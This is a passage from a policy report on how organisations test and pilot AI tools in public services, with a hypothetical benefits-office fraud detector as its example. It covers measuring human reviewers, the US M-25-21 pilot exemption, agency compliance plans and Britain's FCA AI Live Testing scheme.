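A reviewer of finished cases can take as long as they need and may know how each case turned out. They can also see patterns that don't show in a single case, such as a clerk who accepts every flag. Regular review of Uber's videos would have been this kind of supervision, applied to the operators.

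Checking only a sample of claims delays the discovery of faults. Suppose a fault in the benefits tool affects two of the 100 claims each week. A clerk who checks every claim has two chances a week to notice it. A reviewer who checks a random 10% will see an affected claim about once every five weeks, by which time the fault will have affected about ten claimants. Sampling is therefore far better suited to errors the office can correct, such as a short delay in payment, than to errors that lead to an eviction or a dangerous prescription.

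### When the checks are relaxed

A supervised live trial measures the system and its supervisor together. The table shows the results for the benefits office if clerks dismiss 13 of the 19 mistaken flags and one of the four correct ones, and refer no unflagged claims.

| Per 100 claims | Sound claims investigated | Bad claims missed | Total wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks without the tool | 7 | 3 | 10 |
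| Tool, with clerks checking each flag | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Tool, with flags going straight to investigators | 19 | 1 | 20 |

The trial would show that the tool reduced wrong decisions from 10% to 8%. If the office took this as proof that the tool worked and stopped checking flags to save money, wrong decisions would rise to 20%, twice the rate before it bought the tool, even though the software had not changed since the trial.

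Removing the supervisor can also improve results. In the SNAP experiment, caseworkers with a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate scored 76%, so copying its answers would have served clients better. But the researchers knew the chatbot's accuracy because they had set it. An office that knows only the combined score cannot tell whether its clerks are improving the tool's results or making them worse. Average accuracy also isn't all that matters, because a clerk who makes more mistakes than the tool may still catch the few tool errors that would leave someone homeless.

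Checks can weaken after launch without anyone deciding to relax them. During a trial, clerks know the office is watching, and they may have fewer claims to handle than they will later. The trial results apply after launch only if the office keeps the checks in place and keeps giving clerks enough time to do them.

California deals with this by requiring separate test miles with the driver's seat empty. Utah, however, did not set a rate of agreement that Doctronic must reach before its doctors relax their checks.

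### Measuring the supervisor's contribution

The easiest remedy is to save each output before anyone corrects it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. In the benefits office, clerks could decide a random sample of claims before seeing whether the tool had flagged them. Once investigators had established the right answers, the office could calculate separate error rates for the clerks, the tool and the two together. Asking for an initial decision on every claim would be slower, and might make clerks think harder during the trial than they would after launch.

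*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that a low count of corrections can mean either that the model is accurate or that reviewers are not looking closely. It cites a study of AI that extracted hospital quality data, in which human error explained nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and staff. Someone therefore has to examine the disagreements instead of assuming that the person was right.

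The office can also plant errors to see how many the clerks catch. Suppose it adds 40 invented valid claims, each wrongly flagged, to the clerks' work over six months, and the clerks dismiss 27 of those flags, or 68%. Over the same period they dismiss 338 mistaken flags on real claims. If the invented claims are as hard to judge as the real ones, there were about 500 mistaken flags on real claims, and about 160 got through. But with only 40 planted claims, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 81%, so the number that got through could be anywhere from about 80 to 325.

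The planted errors should be rare and the clerks should work at their normal pace, or the test will overstate how many errors they catch. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how much effort can matter, although its reviewer was an AI model checking another AI's drafts about company accounts. The model caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, 48% with three lines and all of them with nine. Clerks' catch rate may drop similarly if they have half an hour for each flag during the trial and five minutes after launch.

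If the office still wants to reduce checking, it should do so in steps, setting an error threshold for each step in advance and applying it to the tool's uncorrected output. It might first let flags on simple claims go straight to investigators, provided no more than one in four of those flags has been wrong, while clerks keep approving flags on disability claims. If that goes well, it could move disability claims to sample review under a stricter threshold. At each step, it should measure errors again and restore the earlier checks if the error rate exceeds the threshold. About five in six of the benefits tool's flags are wrong, so it is far from ready for the first step.

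## How a required trial differs from a pilot

If the benefits office used its tool on live claims for six months, the clerks' work would look the same whether the office called it a trial or a pilot. The two differ in what the office must settle beforehand and what happens if the results are bad.

| | Required trial | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether the system may launch | To learn whether the system is useful and how staff would work with it |
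| Criteria | Set beforehand, though sometimes vaguely | Optional |
| Supervision | Usually an outside authority that can refuse or stop the trial | Usually the organisation's own managers |
| Consent | Varies: normally needed from patients, but not from other road users | Varies: US agencies must offer a choice "when possible" |
| End | A set period or amount of testing | Often left open |
| Publication | Results go to the authority, which may publish some | Usually up to the organisation |
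| After a failure | The system cannot launch until it passes | The organisation can stop, extend the pilot or launch anyway |

The last row matters most. Suppose the office hopes the tool will cut wrong decisions from 10% to 8%, but the rate rises to 11%. In a required trial with 8% as the pass mark, the tool could not launch. In a pilot, the manager could say that the clerks were still learning and ask for another three months. She might be right, but she could give the same reason again three months later.

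Criteria and an end date make it harder for a pilot to become permanent by default. Without an end date, nobody may ever have to decide whether to continue. The clerks get used to the flags, the organisation keeps paying the vendor, and going back to the old process starts to look riskier than carrying on. A pilot doesn't oblige an organisation to stop, though the organisation can commit itself to stopping, as Amsterdam did when Smart Check missed its two criteria.

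People who run pilots also define failure differently, as the technology never reaching full use. ACT-IAC's *Pilots to Production* (2026), a white paper from a forum for government and industry technologists, concludes that many government pilots fail because of weak governance, security, commitment or planning for change, not technical faults. By that measure, even a harmful fraud detector succeeds if the agency adopts it.

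### The US exemption for pilots

Under M-25-21, a US agency can run a pilot of high-impact AI without meeting the seven safeguards, including the test and the impact assessment. Vought set four conditions:

- the pilot is limited in scale and duration
- the agency's chief AI officer certifies that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certificate centrally
- people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out when possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice
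- the agency applies the safeguards where practicable

The memorandum doesn't limit how many people a pilot may cover or how many months it may last. OMB's instructions for the yearly inventory don't clarify this, because they define a pilot as a use deployed "in a limited test or pilot capacity". An agency that handles a million claims a year could reasonably call a pilot with 50,000 of them limited, since that is only 5%. At its usual error rates, the benefits tool would wrongly flag 9,500 of those claims. Even if clerks dismissed about two-thirds of these flags, 3,000 people with sound claims would face an investigation.

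The opt-out may not protect those people. A claimant whose form passes through the tool doesn't obviously "interact with the AI", while the clerk who reads the flag does. Under this wording, an agency could offer the choice to its clerks but not to claimants. That reading seems wrong, because informed choice is surely meant to protect those who bear the risk.

Even on the broader reading, the agency could argue that no useful opt-out from fraud detection is possible for claimants. The Biden administration accepted a similar argument. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a reply to public comments, explains that an opt-out may be inappropriate where AI serves solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud. It also suggests consulting a representative group where consulting the people under investigation is impractical. Before a pilot,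 the benefits office could likewise ask disability organisations how a month's delay would affect their members.

The fourth condition is potentially the strongest. Running the tool on 1,000 old claims takes an afternoon, so an agency would struggle to call it impracticable. The agency could also train its clerks and let claimants use the existing appeal process. Read seriously, the exemption excuses an agency only from work it cannot reasonably do before or during a pilot. But the agency decides what is practicable, and its chief AI officer doesn't have to explain that decision to anyone outside the agency.

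A waiver is harder to get than a pilot certificate, even though it may excuse an agency from only one safeguard. An agency must justify a waiver in writing, report it to the White House budget office and publish a summary. Vought required none of this for a pilot certificate. An agency that can't finish testing before a deadline therefore has a reason to call its project a pilot, which may partly explain why waivers are rare.

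### The 2024 rule

OMB's previous memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024), had no general exemption for pilots. It exempted an agency from the safeguards only when the agency was using AI solely to evaluate a possible purchase, or solely to meet the memorandum's own requirements, for example by testing the AI in controlled conditions. The exemption for evaluating purchases did not cover a product the agency was already using in its operations.

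The memorandum instead treated closely monitored pilots as the last stage of testing, meant to supply the final evidence for deciding whether to launch. Under M-25-21, an agency can run a pilot before it has done any of the required testing.

The older text required agencies to complete the safeguards before using the AI, and one safeguard was an independent evaluation that drew on the results of real-world testing. If a pilot on live claims counted as use, the office needed the evaluation before the pilot, but the evaluator might need the pilot's results. The most sensible solution was to treat a small, closely watched pilot as controlled testing, then complete the evaluation before a wider release. OMB did not define "controlled" in the main text, so an agency could have stretched that exclusion too.

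### The benefits tool under both rules

Suppose a federal benefits office wants one team, which handles 20 of the 100 weekly claims, to use the tool for six months. The team would process 520 claims in that time. If the clerks checked the flags as accurately as before, about 31 people with sound claims would face an investigation.

Under M-24-10, the office would first have had to write an impact assessment and test the tool in realistic conditions, most naturally through a silent trial. The office could then have run the pilot as its last test, watching for differences between groups of claimants. Before extending the tool to all 100 weekly claims, it would have needed the independent evaluation. It would also have had to tell claimants when the tool's use led to an adverse decision, a duty that Vought dropped.

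Under M-25-21, the office could start once the chief AI officer had signed the certificate, if it also met the other conditions. It should still run the tool on the old claims, since that is clearly practicable. A silent trial is practicable too, but an official in a hurry might argue that waiting several months would defeat the purpose of a pilot. After the six months, the office would have to complete the test and the impact assessment before launch, and it could use the pilot's results in both.

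The office might instead ask for another six months, then expand the pilot to a second team. By the third extension, it would be hard to argue that the pilot still had a "limited duration." But the official who certified the pilot would also judge whether it had gone on too long, and the memorandum doesn't require that official to look at the results before extending it.

Agencies seem to treat the exemption differently. The General Services Administration (GSA) provides buildings and technology to other agencies. Its *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025) exempts evaluating products before a purchase, examining AI whose provider is a target of enforcement, and research and development. The plan does not list pilots among its exemptions, although the agency runs several. GSA requires an impact statement, a plan for testing in a real-world context and an independent evaluation before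 it uses any other high-impact AI. This policy is close to the 2024 rule and stricter than M-25-21 requires.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) emphasized speed more. In its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), it promised policies that encourage "piloting, maturing and scaling use cases". It planned a standard procedure for waivers but set out none for certifying pilots, though it did plan to develop risk-management measures for high-impact uses as they mature beyond the pilot stage. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) observes that M-25-21's flexible, agency-driven approach makes consistent implementation harder. For example, the same fraud detector might need a real-world test plan at GSA but only a certificate at another agency.

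### How many pilots there are

Agencies listed 3,611 AI uses in the 2025 inventory, of which 440 (12%) were pilots, according to AI Analytics. Another 1,479 were being developed or purchased, and 1,040 were fully deployed.

The number of high-impact pilots is less clear because AI Analytics does not divide the 445 high-impact uses by stage. If pilots were high-impact at the same rate as all uses in the inventory, there would be about 54. The true number could be much higher or lower because high-impact uses are concentrated in a few agencies. OMB's data file records the stage and label of each use, so the government could easily publish the count.

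Checking whether those pilots meet the four conditions would be much harder. OMB's inventory form has a field for a pilot's start date but none for its planned end date, the number of people it affects or whether the chief AI officer has certified it. Agencies can also leave the risk-management answers blank for pilots, so an agency that has tested its AI carefully and one that has done nothing can have identical public entries. Adding an end date and a link to the certificate would take agencies very little effort.

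### Pilots that went on

Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate reader from operation back to pilot status in the federal inventory. The exemption for pilots covers a "proposed" use, which hardly describes a tool already in use. The agency may have reduced the tool's scale, but the new label alone does not show that it did.

In Britain, South Wales Police began a trial of live facial recognition at public events in 2017. Over the next two years, the force used it about 50 times and may have scanned half a million faces, almost all of them belonging to people the police were not looking for. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled this use unlawful, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to use the cameras. The court also found that the force had a legal duty to check for bias even during a trial, and had not done enough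 to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

E-Verify, a US government programme outside AI, shows how long a pilot can last. It began in 1997 as the Basic Pilot, which let employers check new workers' right to work against official records. Congress authorised it for four years, then repeatedly extended it and opened it to employers in every state, but by 2025 had still not made it permanent. The expiry dates forced Congress to reconsider whether to continue the pilot, and M-25-21 does not require agencies to do the same.

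These cases show that calling a system a pilot does little to limit how many people it affects. They can't show how often pilots become permanent, because neither the police trial nor E-Verify ran under the US exemption, and a pilot that ended quietly after three months would attract no attention.

### The case for the exemption

An agency cannot write a good impact assessment of a tool it has never used, because the tool's benefits, costs and effects on people depend on how clerks respond to its flags. If the benefits office must complete the assessment before using the tool on real claims, much of it will be guesswork. Canada's peer reviewers face the same difficulty.

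Early paperwork can also waste effort. Suppose an agency wants to try ten tools, a full assessment takes two months of staff time, and only two of the tools turn out to be useful. Assessing all ten beforehand takes 20 months, while assessing only the two useful ones after the agency has tried them takes four. If every tool must be assessed first, managers may try only the safest ideas, or none.

Brookings found some evidence for this worry. Several government technologists who had taken pilots into wider use stressed that a supportive supervisor had explicitly allowed them to experiment. Without that support, even talented staff may choose conventional methods. AI also changes so fast that a pilot may be obsolete before the agency can expand it, and an office that spends a year preparing for a test could end up testing an outdated product.

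These are good reasons to postpone a long assessment, but they don't justify exposing claimants to an untested tool. A mistaken flag delays someone's rent just as much during a pilot as after launch. The interviews show that staff want support from their managers, not that the safeguards stopped them from learning. If ACT-IAC is right that weak governance is a common reason pilots fail, settling some of these matters early could help good tools reach full use.

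The exemption makes most sense for silent trials and for pilots in which a mistake wastes only staff time. For a live fraud detector, a better rule would postpone the full assessment but still require a test on representative data, a maximum number of claimants, an end date and a published statement of what would stop the pilot. The office could write the last three on one page. If it extended the pilot, it would then have to explain why to people who could compare the results with its original promise.

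### Britain's AI Live Testing

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in Britain, runs a scheme called AI Live Testing that falls between a required trial and an ordinary pilot. Companies volunteer to try AI products in real markets with the regulator's support and oversight. Advai, a company that tests AI, provides technical help.

The FCA proposed the scheme in April 2025 and received 67 responses, according to the summary page for its feedback statement (FCA, 2025). Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that respondents saw it as a constructive and timely step towards transparency and trust. The first companies joined that October.

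The FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026) says AI Live Testing is for companies with a mature product they intend to launch soon. The regulator wants to help them escape "POC paralysis", in which a product works as a proof of concept but never reaches customers. Companies at an earlier stage can use a separate service, the Supercharged Sandbox. The regulator also hopes to learn how AI could change financial markets and use this to shape its approach (FCA, 2025).

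The first group included NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows, Gain Credit, Homeprotect and Snorkl, according to Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026). FCA (2026) lists eight participants in the second group: Barclays, UBS, Experian, GoCardless, Aereve, Coadjute, Palindrome and Lloyds Banking Group, which owns Scottish Widows. The second group began testing in April 2026 and was due to finish by the end of the year.

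The second group's products include tools that explain credit scores, check identities, detect money laundering, let AI agents make payments, and help people choose investments. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that the tests involve real customers. The tools that detect money laundering pose much the same consent problem as the benefits tool, since guilty customers are likely to opt out.

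AI Live Testing shares several features with a required trial. An outside regulator, the FCA, observes the tests and has promised to publish an evaluation, and the second group's tests have an end date. The FCA has also named the participants, whereas trials under Article 60 of the EU AI Act can stay out of public view. But a British bank can launch an AI product under the ordinary financial rules without joining or completing the scheme, so a cautious bank may spend months under observation while a rival launches right away.

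The FCA had published no evaluation of the tests by early December 2026 but plans to release one in the first quarter of 2027. Neopay's *FCA announces second cohort for AI Live Testing* (2026) notes that a report on good and poor practice was due before the end of 2026. The companies that volunteered are probably more confident in their products than the average company, so even excellent results would be weak evidence about financial AI in general. The most useful figure in the evaluation would be how many companies changed, delayed or dropped a product because of the results.
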